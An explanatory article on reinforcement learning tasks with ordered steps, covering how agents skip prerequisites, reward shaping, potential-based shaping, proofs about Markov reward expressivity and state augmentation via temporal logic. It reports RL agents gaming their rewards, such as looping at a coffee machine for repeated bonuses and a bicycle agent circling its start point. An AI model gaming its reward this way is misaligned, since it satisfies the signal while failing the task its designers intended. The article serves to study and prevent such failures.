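# Skipped prerequisites: when a reward cannot check the order in which an agent did things

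## How an agent gets paid for a delivery without fetching anything

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. A human designer usually writes the rule that produces the reward, with the aim of getting the agent to do a particular task.

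Many tasks have steps that should happen in order. A robot should fetch the coffee and then bring it to the office; a character in a game should find the key and then pass the door. Designers often reward only the last step, because it is the one they care about and the easiest to detect. This works as long as the last step cannot happen without the earlier ones. When it can, the agent may learn to go straight to the last step. A *prerequisite* is a step that the designer intends to happen before the agent reaches the rewarded final condition. A *skipped prerequisite* is one that did not happen before the agent collected the reward.

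### A corridor with a coffee machine

An agent starts in cell 4 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The coffee machine is in cell 0 and the office is cell 6. On each step the agent moves one cell left or right, and it picks up coffee whenever it enters cell 0. The designer wants the agent to bring coffee to the office. Entering the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. Every other move earns 0. The corridor is a simplified version of an example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) that is set on an office floor with coffee, mail and breakable decorations.

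The *state* is the description of the present situation that the reward, and usually the agent, relies on. Here it is only the number of the agent's cell, so it does not include whether the agent has coffee. The *history*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions so far in the episode. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a *memoryless policy* chooses each action based only on the current state.

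The agent maximises the *return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor*. If that factor is 0.9 and the reward on step 1 is not discounted, a reward of 1 on step n adds 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ to the return.

The direct walk, from cell 4 to 5 to 6, takes 2 steps and returns 0.9. The walk by way of the coffee machine takes 10 steps, 4 to the left and 6 to the right, and returns 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. The return for reaching the office without coffee is therefore more than twice the return for delivering it.

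The agent is optimising correctly, and a better learning algorithm would only find the direct walk sooner. An untrained agent that moves left or right at random from cell 4 happens to pass the coffee machine before the office in one episode out of three. It therefore appears to follow the intended order more often than the trained agent, which walks straight to the office.

Adjusting the numbers doesn't help either. A reward of 10 at the office multiplies both returns by ten, so the direct walk still has the higher return. A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap but never reverses it (at 0.99, the direct walk returns 0.99 and the coffee walk about 0.914). Without discounting, the two walks tie, so the agent still has no reason to prefer the one that fetches the coffee.

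The reward the designer wrote does not match the task the designer had in mind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then chooses a signal, such as a reward, to convey it to Bob. In the corridor, Alice wants Bob to bring coffee, but the signal she has sent is "be at the office soon", and Bob is doing that well.

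### Two histories with the same ending

Whether Alice could have written a better rule depends on what the rule may take as input. A *state-based reward*, which the literature calls a Markov reward, is a function r(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state. It cannot depend on anything earlier.

On both walks, the agent's last move is right from cell 5 into cell 6. Any reward function that uses only the starting cell, the action and the next cell gives the same reward both times, but the designer thinks one arrival deserves 1 and the other deserves 0. Two histories form a *same-ending pair* if they end in the same state, action and next state but deserve different rewards.

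The general condition follows directly. A state-based reward can honour the order, in the sense of paying every arrival what it deserves, only if no same-ending pair exists among the histories that can actually occur. If there is no such pair, the deserved reward is already a function of the last move, and the designer can simply write it down. If there is one, no cleverness in choosing the function will separate its two members. (Whether some other state-based reward could still make the right walk the most profitable one, say by paying at the coffee machine too, is a different question, and the one that bonuses for earlier steps raise. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no state-based reward works even in this looser sense.)

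*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) explains why someone might choose a state that leaves out the coffee. It is usually easy to find a state that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, but harder to find one that also determines its reward. The paper's example is a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. In the corridor, the cell number perfectly predicts where the next move will lead, so it looks like a complete description, but it omits information that affects only the reward.

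A richer state does not necessarily fix this. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) describes a grid world in which the agent receives a picture of the whole grid at every step and has to visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door. The picture shows which item the agent is standing on now, but not which ones it visited before.

Ignoring history can make reward predictions much less accurate, even in a simple task. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built a task called Key, in which an agent moves about a plane and earns reward inside a treasure zone only if it has first passed through a key zone. The state contains only the agent's position. They trained several models to predict the total reward of whole trajectories and tested them on trajectories not used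 in training. The model that scored each step independently had a mean squared error of 7.76, while models that carried a memory along the trajectory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. A program, not people, labelled the trajectories, so the result is little evidence about human judgement.

### What the reward lacks and what the policy lacks

Suppose the designer repairs the reward by having a supervisor watch the entire episode and give a reward of 1 at the office only if the agent has been to cell 0. This is a *history-dependent reward* (non-Markovian, in the literature), which means it can differ for the same current step depending on what came before. The direct walk now correctly gets no reward.

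The agent may still be unable to do the task. In cell 4, it has to go left before it gets the coffee and right afterwards, but a memoryless policy that makes a fixed choice in each cell has only one action there. If that action is "right", the agent arrives without coffee, and if it is "left", the agent never gets past cell 4. It earns 0 in both cases. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every cell between the two ends will sometimes get the coffee and return with it by chance, but its average return is about 0.018, compared with 0.387 for an agent that can tell whether it has the coffee yet.

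The reward and the policy may each lack information about earlier steps, and fixing one does not fix the other. The memoryless agent got stuck at cell 4 even under the supervisor's reward. Under the original reward, an agent with a perfect memory remembers that it has no coffee but still walks to the office, because 0.9 is more than 0.387.

The second deficit is easy to overlook because designers tend to expect that correcting the reward will correct the behaviour. Early and colleagues tested for it by giving some agents the exact reward for their tasks, including Key, but letting them observe only the ordinary state. Those agents did poorly, while agents that also received the hidden information (in Key, whether they had the key) did much better. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same point in theory, saying that when the reward depends on a stage of the task, the agent should take that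 stage into account when it chooses its actions. Bacchus and colleagues point out that if the policy maps whole histories to actions, there are so many histories that finding a good policy takes a great deal of computation. Most of the remedies are therefore attempts to keep a small part of the history, ideally the part that matters.

How much information the policy lacks depends on what the agent can observe, which is hard to judge from the wording of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Open Two Doors* describes a small grid-world task in which the agent must open one door and then another. The doors face opposite directions, so the agent cannot see whether the one behind it is open, and the task requires a policy with memory. The Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* describes a similar-sounding task, in which the agent must open a red door and then a blue door facing the opposite direction,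 but says this task is "surprisingly" solvable without memory. A plausible reason is that the agent can stand where its view distinguishes the two stages.

### When a lock does the work

Keys and doors are the standard example of ordered steps, and at first they seem to contradict everything above. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square on the other side. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the square and 0 for failing to. No agent skips the key, even though picking it up and unlocking the door earn nothing. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a similar task and states that neither step is rewarded.

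The reason is that the door is locked. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a version of the task in which the action that opens the door works only when the agent holds the key and stands correctly in front of the door. The agent therefore can't reach the square without the key, so one of the two histories that would have ended in the same state can't occur, and a state-based reward doesn't need to distinguish them. The environment enforces the order in this task, but nothing in the corridor stops the agent from walking into the office empty-handed, so only the reward can enforce the order there.

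Designers can confuse these two situations because the reward is the same in both, given when the agent arrives. Whether that is safe depends on walls and locks that aren't represented in the reward's code. Changing them can let the agent skip the fetch even if the code stays the same.

The most obvious such change is a door that is open for some other reason, perhaps because another agent opened it or an earlier episode left it open. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) has a task in which the agent must open a box of a given colour, pick up the key inside and open a door of a given colour. The instruction lists all three steps, but the formula for success tests only whether the right door is open. This is harmless in the grid, because the door starts locked. The key, though, stands for supplies that a drone carries, and the door for a car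 or a person in need. If a designer used the same test for a real car whose driver had already opened the door, the test would pass with no supplies delivered.

A gap in the wall of *Door Key* would also let the agent bypass the door and reach the green square without touching the key. If the gap shortens the trip, the agent gets a higher reward, because the formula gives more for fewer steps.

The problem can also come from where the designer places the reward. Someone who wants a door unlocked may find it convenient to reward the agent for reaching a square beyond it, assuming that every path there goes through the door. That assumption fails if the agent starts some episodes on the far side. The Key task of Early and colleagues is the limiting case. It has no wall blocking the way to the treasure, so the reward alone has to enforce the order.

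### Five views of the remedy

When nothing in the environment stops an agent from skipping a step, designers and researchers disagree about how to enforce the order. Some keep the final reward unchanged and add bonuses for the earlier steps, so that the agent also earns reward for walking to the coffee machine. Others add a record to the state, such as a flag that says "coffee picked up", so that the walk that collects the coffee and the walk that skips it no longer end in the same state. A third group specifies the order formally, either in a temporal logic or as a reward machine, a small device that tracks events in the episode and gives reward according to the stage reached. The last two approaches are often combined. Bacchus and colleagues, for example, start from logical formulas and construct the enlarged state automatically.

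The fourth view is that designers often cannot state the order, though they recognise a good episode when they see one, so people should judge whole trajectories and a model should learn the reward from their judgements. The fifth view is that there is not always a problem. If the designer wants coffee in the office and does not care how it got there, the reward should test only for the coffee. If somebody installed a second machine in cell 5, for example, a reward that required a visit to cell 0 would send the agent on a long, unnecessary walk.

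That last disagreement is partly about whether the designer wants the order as part of the task or is only guessing at how to accomplish it. The other disagreements are more practical. Somebody has to know the order in advance or supply enough judgements for a model to learn it. Something has to detect that a step took place, and an agent seeking reward may find the detector's mistakes before the designer does. Each remedy for the reward also has to include a way for the agent to know whether it should now turn left or right, which was the question in cell 4.

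## Paying a bonus for each earlier step

The most common fix keeps the office reward and adds a bonus for entering the cell with the coffee machine. The new reward is still state-based, so the designer doesn't have to change the state, the agent or the learning algorithm. Researchers call adding such bonuses *reward shaping*.

### What bonuses do well

Parr (2024) explains the idea in the lecture slides *Shaping* with the example of a dog that has to fetch slippers. A trainer who rewards only the finished task may never give a reward, because a dog behaving at random may never bring the slippers. The trainer therefore rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. An untrained agent has the same problem. If a task has five stages and an agent moving at random has a one-in-three chance of getting through each, it receives the final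 reward in about one episode out of 243. Bonuses for the earlier stages let it start learning much sooner.

Bonuses also require little work from the designer. Demonstrating a whole task can be hard for a person because they have to steer the agent through it. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that supplying subgoals only requires thinking of a few representative states along a good route.

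Sometimes a bonus does enforce the order. Suppose two one-way passages replace the corridor. One reaches the office in 2 steps, and the other takes 10 steps and passes the coffee machine on the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of b at the machine, the short passage returns 0.9 and the long one returns 0.729b + 0.387. Any b above about 0.703 makes the long passage better. The agent can't turn round, so it collects the bonus at most once. It doesn't need a memory either, because it never has to take different actions in the same cell.

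This example is one case of a general result. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that for any memoryless policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some state-based reward makes that policy optimal. Their construction gives 0 for the policy's action and −1 for every other action. A designer can use such a reward to enforce an order whenever the intended route never requires two different actions in the same state. The original corridor does not meet this condition, because the route requires two different actions in cell 4, for example.

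### A bonus the agent can collect again

Suppose the agent in the earlier corridor earns a bonus b every time it enters cell 0, and episodes have no length limit. Fetching once and delivering returns 0.729b + 0.387, as in the long passage, so b must exceed about 0.703 for this to beat the direct walk.

The bonus must also be small enough that the agent leaves the machine. When the agent has just picked up its first coffee, the office is six steps away, and walking there is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. Stepping into cell 1 and back to earn another b, then walking to the office, is worth 0.9b + 0.81 × 0.590. Leaving at once is better only if b is below about 0.125.

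No b is both above 0.703 and below 0.125. Changing the discount factor γ doesn't help, because the lower limit, γ⁻² − γ⁶, is greater than the upper limit, γ⁴ − γ⁶, for every γ below 1.

Increasing b changes the agent's best behaviour, but never to the one the designer wants. For b up to about 0.235, the direct walk is still best. Above that, the agent does best by walking to the machine and stepping in and out of cell 0 forever, repeatedly collecting coffee but never delivering it. This returns about 3.84b.

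Real training runs have produced the same kind of loop. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which analyses rewards written by a language model, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes.

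### A bonus the agent can collect once

Giving the bonus only for the first coffee removes the agent's reason to linger, because it can then earn more only at the office. But the reward now has to treat the first entry into cell 0 differently from the second, even though the cell number is the same both times. The reward is therefore no longer a function of the corridor's original state, and both the reward and the agent need a record of whether the agent has already received the bonus.

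Even with a record, how large the bonus must be depends on where the agent starts. If it starts in cell s, the bonus must exceed 0.9⁶⁻²ˢ − 0.9⁶.

| Start cell | Steps straight to the office | Steps by way of the machine | Bonus must exceed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 0.993 |

If a designer tests from cell 4 and chooses a bonus of 0.8, the agent fetches coffee when it starts there but skips it when it starts from cell 5. A bonus of 1 would make the agent fetch coffee wherever it starts in this corridor, but a bigger building needs a bigger bonus. If the agent starts one step from the office and 20 steps from the machine, the bonus has to exceed about 7.3, more than seven times the reward for the delivery.

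The thresholds exist because arriving without coffee still earns the full reward of 1. The bonus can only make getting coffee first worth more. A designer who can't predict the distances can't know how large to make the bonus.

### Paying for two events is not paying for their order

In the corridor, the episode ends at the office, so the agent can collect the bonus only before it gets there. Many tasks have no such cut-off. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, entering the office no longer ends the episode, and each event earns a reward once, r_c for the coffee and r_o for the office. If the agent goes left first, it reaches the machine on step 3 and the office on step 9. If it goes right first, it reaches the office on step 3 and the machine on step 9.

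In general, if coffee comes at time i and the office at time j (counting from 0), the return is r_cγⁱ + r_oγʲ. Subtracting the return for the opposite order leaves

(r_c − r_o)(γⁱ − γʲ).

When coffee comes first, i is smaller than j and the second factor is positive. The intended order therefore has the higher return only if r_c, the reward for getting coffee, is larger than r_o, the reward for visiting the office. With r_c = 0.75 and r_o = 1, the intended order returns about 1.04 and the reverse order about 1.13, so the agent visits the office without coffee and then goes to get it.

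The second factor shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Without discounting, both orders return r_c + r_o, whatever the values of r_c and r_o. A bonus that depends on the state alone can favour one order only by making it worthwhile to collect the larger payment early.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers have known how to add bonuses without creating loops since the 1990s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, introduced *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional

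F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential be 1 in cell 0 and 0 everywhere else. Entering cell 0 earns a bonus of 0.9, and leaving it brings a penalty of 1. On the coffee walk, the agent enters on step 4, which adds 0.729 × 0.9, or about 0.656, to the return. Leaving for cell 1 on step 5 subtracts the same amount, which cancels the bonus.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over a walk of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so the shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, shaping changes the return of every walk from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but that no policy can raise its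 return by looping.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, which is a weakness in the corridor because that policy is to skip the coffee. The direct walk leads by 0.513 both before and after shaping, whatever potential the designer chooses.

Shaping can change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with estimates of its actions' values taken from the same potential. The two make the same updates throughout training. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about where reward lies, which experience can correct. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on the learner's starting estimates and the task's own rewards.

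Ng and colleagues used shaping on an ordered task. As Klassen describes it, an agent in a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to a goal. Their potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The potential could use n only because they had enlarged the state to track the flags. The enlarged state made the order part of the task, and the shaping helped the agent learn it. The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports substantial reductions in learning time from potentials of this kind.

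Later researchers tried to extend the guarantee to bonuses of any form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a conversion for arbitrary state-based bonuses in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can alter the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues' own method shrinks the bonuses during training so that they no longer affect the policy at the end. In the corridor, a fading bonus might send the agent to the machine early in training, but the agent would later have an incentive to switch to the direct walk.

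Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based rewards are the only added rewards guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. A bonus that stops the agent from skipping the coffee has to change the optimal policy, so it can't have that guarantee, and the designer has to check for loops some other way.

### Why no other state-based reward works in the corridor

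A more elaborate reward, with a penalty in cell 5, say, or a different value for every move, would do no better. A result in an appendix to Skalse and Abate's paper shows why. Q*(s, a) is the best return the agent can still get if it takes action a in state s. Under a state-based reward, this number doesn't depend on how the agent reached s. In each state, the optimal actions are the ones with the highest Q*. A memoryless policy is optimal if it picks only from them, and it may pick any of them in each state, regardless of what it picks elsewhere.

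Skalse and Abate state this for memoryless policies. Fetching and then delivering requires memory, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose some state-based reward makes fetch-then-deliver optimal among all policies, including those with memory.

1. On the way back from the machine, the agent moves right from cell 4 and right from cell 5. Both moves must be optimal actions in those cells, or the agent could improve its return by doing something else there.
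2. The agent also begins the episode in cell 4. Moving right has the same Q* there at the start as it has later, because the state is the same.
3. An agent that moves right immediately, and then right again, therefore takes only optimal actions and gets the highest possible return.

So the direct walk is optimal too. A state-based reward can at best produce a tie, which a reward of 0 everywhere also produces.

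One can also see this by comparing one trip to the machine with two. Let D be the return of the direct walk, and let L be what the agent collects on the eight-step round trip from cell 4 to the machine and back. One trip followed by delivery gives a return of C = L + γ⁸D, and two trips followed by delivery give T = L + γ⁸C. For any γ above 0, T is larger than C exactly when C is larger than D. So if the first trip is worth making, the second is too, and the agent then faces the same choice again.

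Changing how the agent discounts rewards doesn't avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work in which the discount factor can differ from one move to the next. Even then, every round trip would consist of the same moves, so each one would shrink later rewards by the same factor.

The argument depends on cell 4 being the same state on both visits. If the state included a step counter, cell 4 at the start and cell 4 eight steps later would be different states, so the reward could differ between them and the agent could act differently in each.

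### Which tasks have a state-based reward

The corridor is a single example, and designers need to know how common such cases are. Abel and colleagues consider three ways in which a designer might define a task:

- as a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse
- as a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- as a ranking of trajectories, which may also be incomplete

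For each definition, they prove that no state-based reward exists for at least one environment and task. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. If both policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which use the same action everywhere, are also optimal. A more familiar case is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. A reward that makes "always up" and "always left" optimal also makes every mixture of the two optimal.

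A ranking of trajectories matches the corridor most closely. The calculation with C, D and T rules out any ranking in which the designer puts one trip to the machine above both no trips and two trips.

Abel and colleagues also give a practical test. For a given environment and task, an algorithm either finds a suitable state-based reward or reports that there isn't one, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

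1. For each acceptable policy, it computes how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards.
2. It does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. It looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal returns and put them above these neighbours by as wide a margin as possible. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists.

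The second step saves most of the work because it is enough to beat the neighbours. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and one of the policies along the way must be a neighbour.

They then ran the test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

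To use the test, a designer needs complete knowledge of a finite environment and must take the state as given. The reward must be free to take any numerical value, because finding a reward limited to a fixed, finite set of values is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The test covers only memoryless policies, so in the corridor a designer couldn't enter fetch-then-deliver as an acceptable policy. Abel and colleagues leave rewards that depend on history for later work, and ask whether the state would then have to change too.

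Their theorem is only that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no state-based reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates it as a claim about every finite environment. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a designer can make any chosen set of actions optimal by rewarding those actions and no others.

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy and the designer usually ends up with an imperfect one. By that standard, even a bonus that makes the intended route optimal may be inadequate. In the one-way passages, suppose that just after the machine, the long route has a side exit that ends the episode with no delivery. With a bonus of 2, an agent that takes the exit gets a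 return of 1.458, compared with 0.9 for walking straight to the office, though neither agent delivers any coffee.

One response is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum for each reward and accepts a policy if its expected return meets every minimum. This handles the two-state counterexample. One reward gives 1 for each use of the second action and has a minimum of 2, while the other gives −1 for each use and has a minimum of −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that never uses the second action scores 0 on the first reward, and one that always uses it scores −10 on the second, so both fail. The two acceptable policies score between these extremes and meet both minimums.

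Miura proves that, for any set of acceptable deterministic memoryless policies, some combination of rewards and minimums separates them from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions with the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The proof may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and the paper doesn't yet give an algorithm for checking its conditions. The proof also doesn't cover policies with memory, which the corridor requires. Extending the scheme to them would not be enough, because the minimums apply to averages over many episodes. Ignoring discounting, an agent could meet a minimum of one coffee per episode by visiting the machine twice in half of its episodes and walking straight to the office in the other half.

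## Recording earlier steps in the state

The proofs that no state-based reward works in the corridor take the state as given, but the designer chose to define it as the cell number alone. One can argue that the problem is this definition, which leaves out whether the agent has coffee, rather than the reward. Once the designer adds that information to the state, an ordinary reward is enough.

If the state contained the entire history, every history-dependent reward would be a function of the state. But Bacchus and colleagues point out that the number of such states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The hard part is finding a small record that still determines the reward. In the corridor, ten moves left or right allow up to 1,024 histories, but the state needs to record only one yes-or-no fact.

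### The corridor with a flag

Suppose the state also includes a flag, which is off at the start and turns on when the agent picks up coffee. This gives 14 states instead of 7, one for each combination of cell and flag setting. (Only 13 can occur, because the agent can't be in cell 0 without coffee.) The reward is 1 for entering the office with the flag on and 0 for every other move.

This is still a state-based reward, but the two walks now end differently. The direct walk ends with a move from cell 5 to cell 6 with the flag off, and it returns 0. The walk via the machine ends with the same move but with the flag on, and it returns 0.387.

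The flag repairs the policy too. These are the best returns the agent can still get from cell 4:

| State | After moving left | After moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4, flag off | 0.387 | 0.314 |
| Cell 4, flag on | 0.729 | 0.9 |

The best action is to move left when the flag is off and right when it is on, so a memoryless policy can now fetch and deliver. The earlier impossibility proof relied on cell 4 being the same state on both visits, but the flag now makes the two visits different states.

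The designer also doesn't have to tune a bonus. When the agent earned the full reward even without coffee, the bonus had to be more than 7.3 if the machine was 20 steps away. Now arriving without coffee earns nothing, so fetching it first is better at any distance. The flag doesn't help the agent find the machine, though. An agent that starts by moving at random still has to complete the right sequence by chance before it can learn from the reward.

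The reward must depend on the flag, and the agent must be able to observe it. Suppose the agent can't, and it learns by estimating the value of each move from each cell. While it moves at random, it has coffee on a third of its arrivals at the office, so its estimate for moving right from cell 5 settles near 1/3. Moving right then has the highest estimated value in every cell. The agent starts walking straight to the office, where it now always arrives without coffee, and the estimate falls towards 0. The same move sometimes earned 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing the agent could observe explained the difference.

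### Deriving the record from a formula

In the corridor, it is obvious which flag to add. For less obvious cases, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) present a method that constructs the record automatically from a description of what deserves reward.

In their coffee-request example, the robot should get no reward for a "spurious delivery" that nobody asked for. They model this as a decision process with non-Markovian reward. It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary decision process, but the reward and the policy can depend on the whole history.

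Nobody can list a reward for every possible history, so the designer writes a few logical formulas and attaches a number to each. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. The formulas come from a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, that refers only to the present and the past. Bacchus and colleagues chose it because an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. It has four temporal operators:

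| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| previously φ | φ was true one step ago |
| once φ | φ is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| always φ | φ is true now and was true at every earlier step |
| φ since ψ | ψ was true at some step up to now, and φ has been true at every step after that one |

The coffee rule is then "delivered and once requested". Because "once" includes the present, a request made at the moment of delivery would count. "Delivered and previously once requested" requires the request to come before delivery.

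Either formula rewards every delivery after the first request, so the agent could earn rewards for any number of cups after a single request. The designer can reward only the first delivery after each request by writing "delivered and previously (not delivered since requested)". The corridor would have a similar problem if entering the office didn't end the episode and the flag stayed on. The agent could fetch one coffee and then collect the reward repeatedly by stepping in and out of the office.

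The next step is to work out what the state must record. Bacchus and colleagues use an operation called *regression*, which takes a formula and the current state and returns what must have been true one step ago for the formula to be true now. Its main rules are:

- A plain fact becomes "true" if it holds in the current state and "false" if it doesn't.
- "Previously φ" becomes φ.
- "Once φ" becomes "(the regression of φ) or once φ".
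- "And" and "not" stay in place while the rules apply to their parts.

The formula for the corridor is "office and once machine". In cell 6, "office" becomes true and "machine" becomes false, which leaves "once machine" as the condition on the previous step. Regressing "once machine" through any cell except cell 0 gives "once machine" again, and regressing it through cell 0 gives "true". The only fact about the past that matters is therefore whether the agent has been to the machine, which is what the flag records.

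The full construction works like this:

1. For each state, collect the formulas that might affect present or future reward. The designer can find them by repeated regression, or just take every part of every reward formula.
2. Label each possible starting state with the collected formulas that are true there. For every state that can follow, use regression to find its label, and add the labelled state if it is new. Keep the original transition probabilities, and continue until nothing new appears.
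3. Give each labelled state the sum of the rewards whose formulas its label makes true.
4. Merge labelled states that differ only in ways that never affect the reward, if the first step collected more than it needed.

For the corridor, this produces the 13 states that can occur. In an example from the paper, two facts P and Q give four original states, and the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The construction gives 12 states. The two states without Q need two versions each, because whether P was true one step ago affects the next reward. The two states with Q need four versions each, because whether P was true two steps ago also affects the current reward.

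Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original, even compared with policies that can use the whole history. The agent updates the label from the ordinary state it observes after each move, so it doesn't have to store the history.

### Cheaper ways to build it

The 1996 method lists every state, and the list can be very long when many variables describe the environment. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) instead add true-or-false variables to a compact description. The corridor needs one variable, "previously once machine", which is true if, one step ago, it was already true or the agent was in cell 0. The number of new variables never exceeds the number of temporal operators in the formulas.

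This is quick, but it adds the same variables to every state, even where they are irrelevant. The 1997 paper relies on planning algorithms that can ignore a variable when it doesn't affect the best action. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If the weather makes any delivery too risky, the planner can ignore when the order came in. The paper also extends the method to actions whose effects depend on history.

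Neither paper reports an implementation. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) built one in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* and added a method that uses formulas about the future. In this method, the formula for the corridor is that once the agent has been to the machine, every arrival at the office will earn a reward. After each step, the program rewrites the formula to express what must hold from then on, and the rewritten formula serves as the record of earlier steps. The planner can then create enlarged states only as its search reaches them.

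The disadvantage is that a designer can accidentally write a rule that gives a reward now for something that happens later. The program detects some of these mistakes only when it reaches a contradiction.

Thiébaux and colleagues compared the methods on hand-written and random problems. The 1997 method and their own did best overall. The simplest 1996 version, which tracks every part of every formula, did worst, often by a factor of ten. Computing the smallest possible state space usually took more time than it saved. The wording of a formula also greatly affected performance, so two designers who want the same behaviour may need quite different amounts of computation.

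All these programs plan with a known model of the environment. An agent that learns by trial and error can use the same record, but it still has to discover the rewarded sequence.

### A taxi that already has the record

Some standard tasks already record earlier steps in the state, though no one describes this as a remedy for skipped prerequisites. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a task in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver them to one of the four, sometimes the same one. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a successful delivery, and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down.

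The taxi problem has 500 states, from 25 taxi positions, 4 destinations and 5 passenger locations. The fifth passenger location is "in the taxi", which records that the pickup has happened. It adds only 100 states to the 400 that the other four locations give. Keeping the original pickup point and adding a separate flag would have doubled the 400 states to 800, but the pickup point no longer matters once the passenger is in the taxi. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) describes a variant in which each passenger has an explicit status, either at the source or in the taxi.

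The rules of the task already prevent the taxi from delivering a passenger it hasn't picked up. The record of whether the passenger is aboard matters mainly for the policy, because it determines whether the taxi should drive to the pickup point or the destination. It also matters when the two places are the same, which happens in a quarter of episodes if each is equally likely to be any of the four locations. Dietterich still requires a pickup and a putdown in those episodes, but a reward that tested only whether the passenger was at the destination would be satisfied before the taxi moved.

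Dietterich also describes a way to keep a record outside the environment's state. His agent runs subroutines, such as one for getting the passenger and one for delivering them, and a stack records which one is running. In the corridor, an agent running "fetch" would go left from cell 4 and an agent running "deliver" would go right, without any flag. This gives the policy the memory it needs but doesn't change the reward, so under the original office reward, an agent that could choose its first subroutine would choose "deliver".

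### Having fetched is not the same as holding

The corridor's flag could mean that the agent has fetched coffee at some point, or that it is holding coffee now. These meanings are the same only if the agent can't lose the cup.

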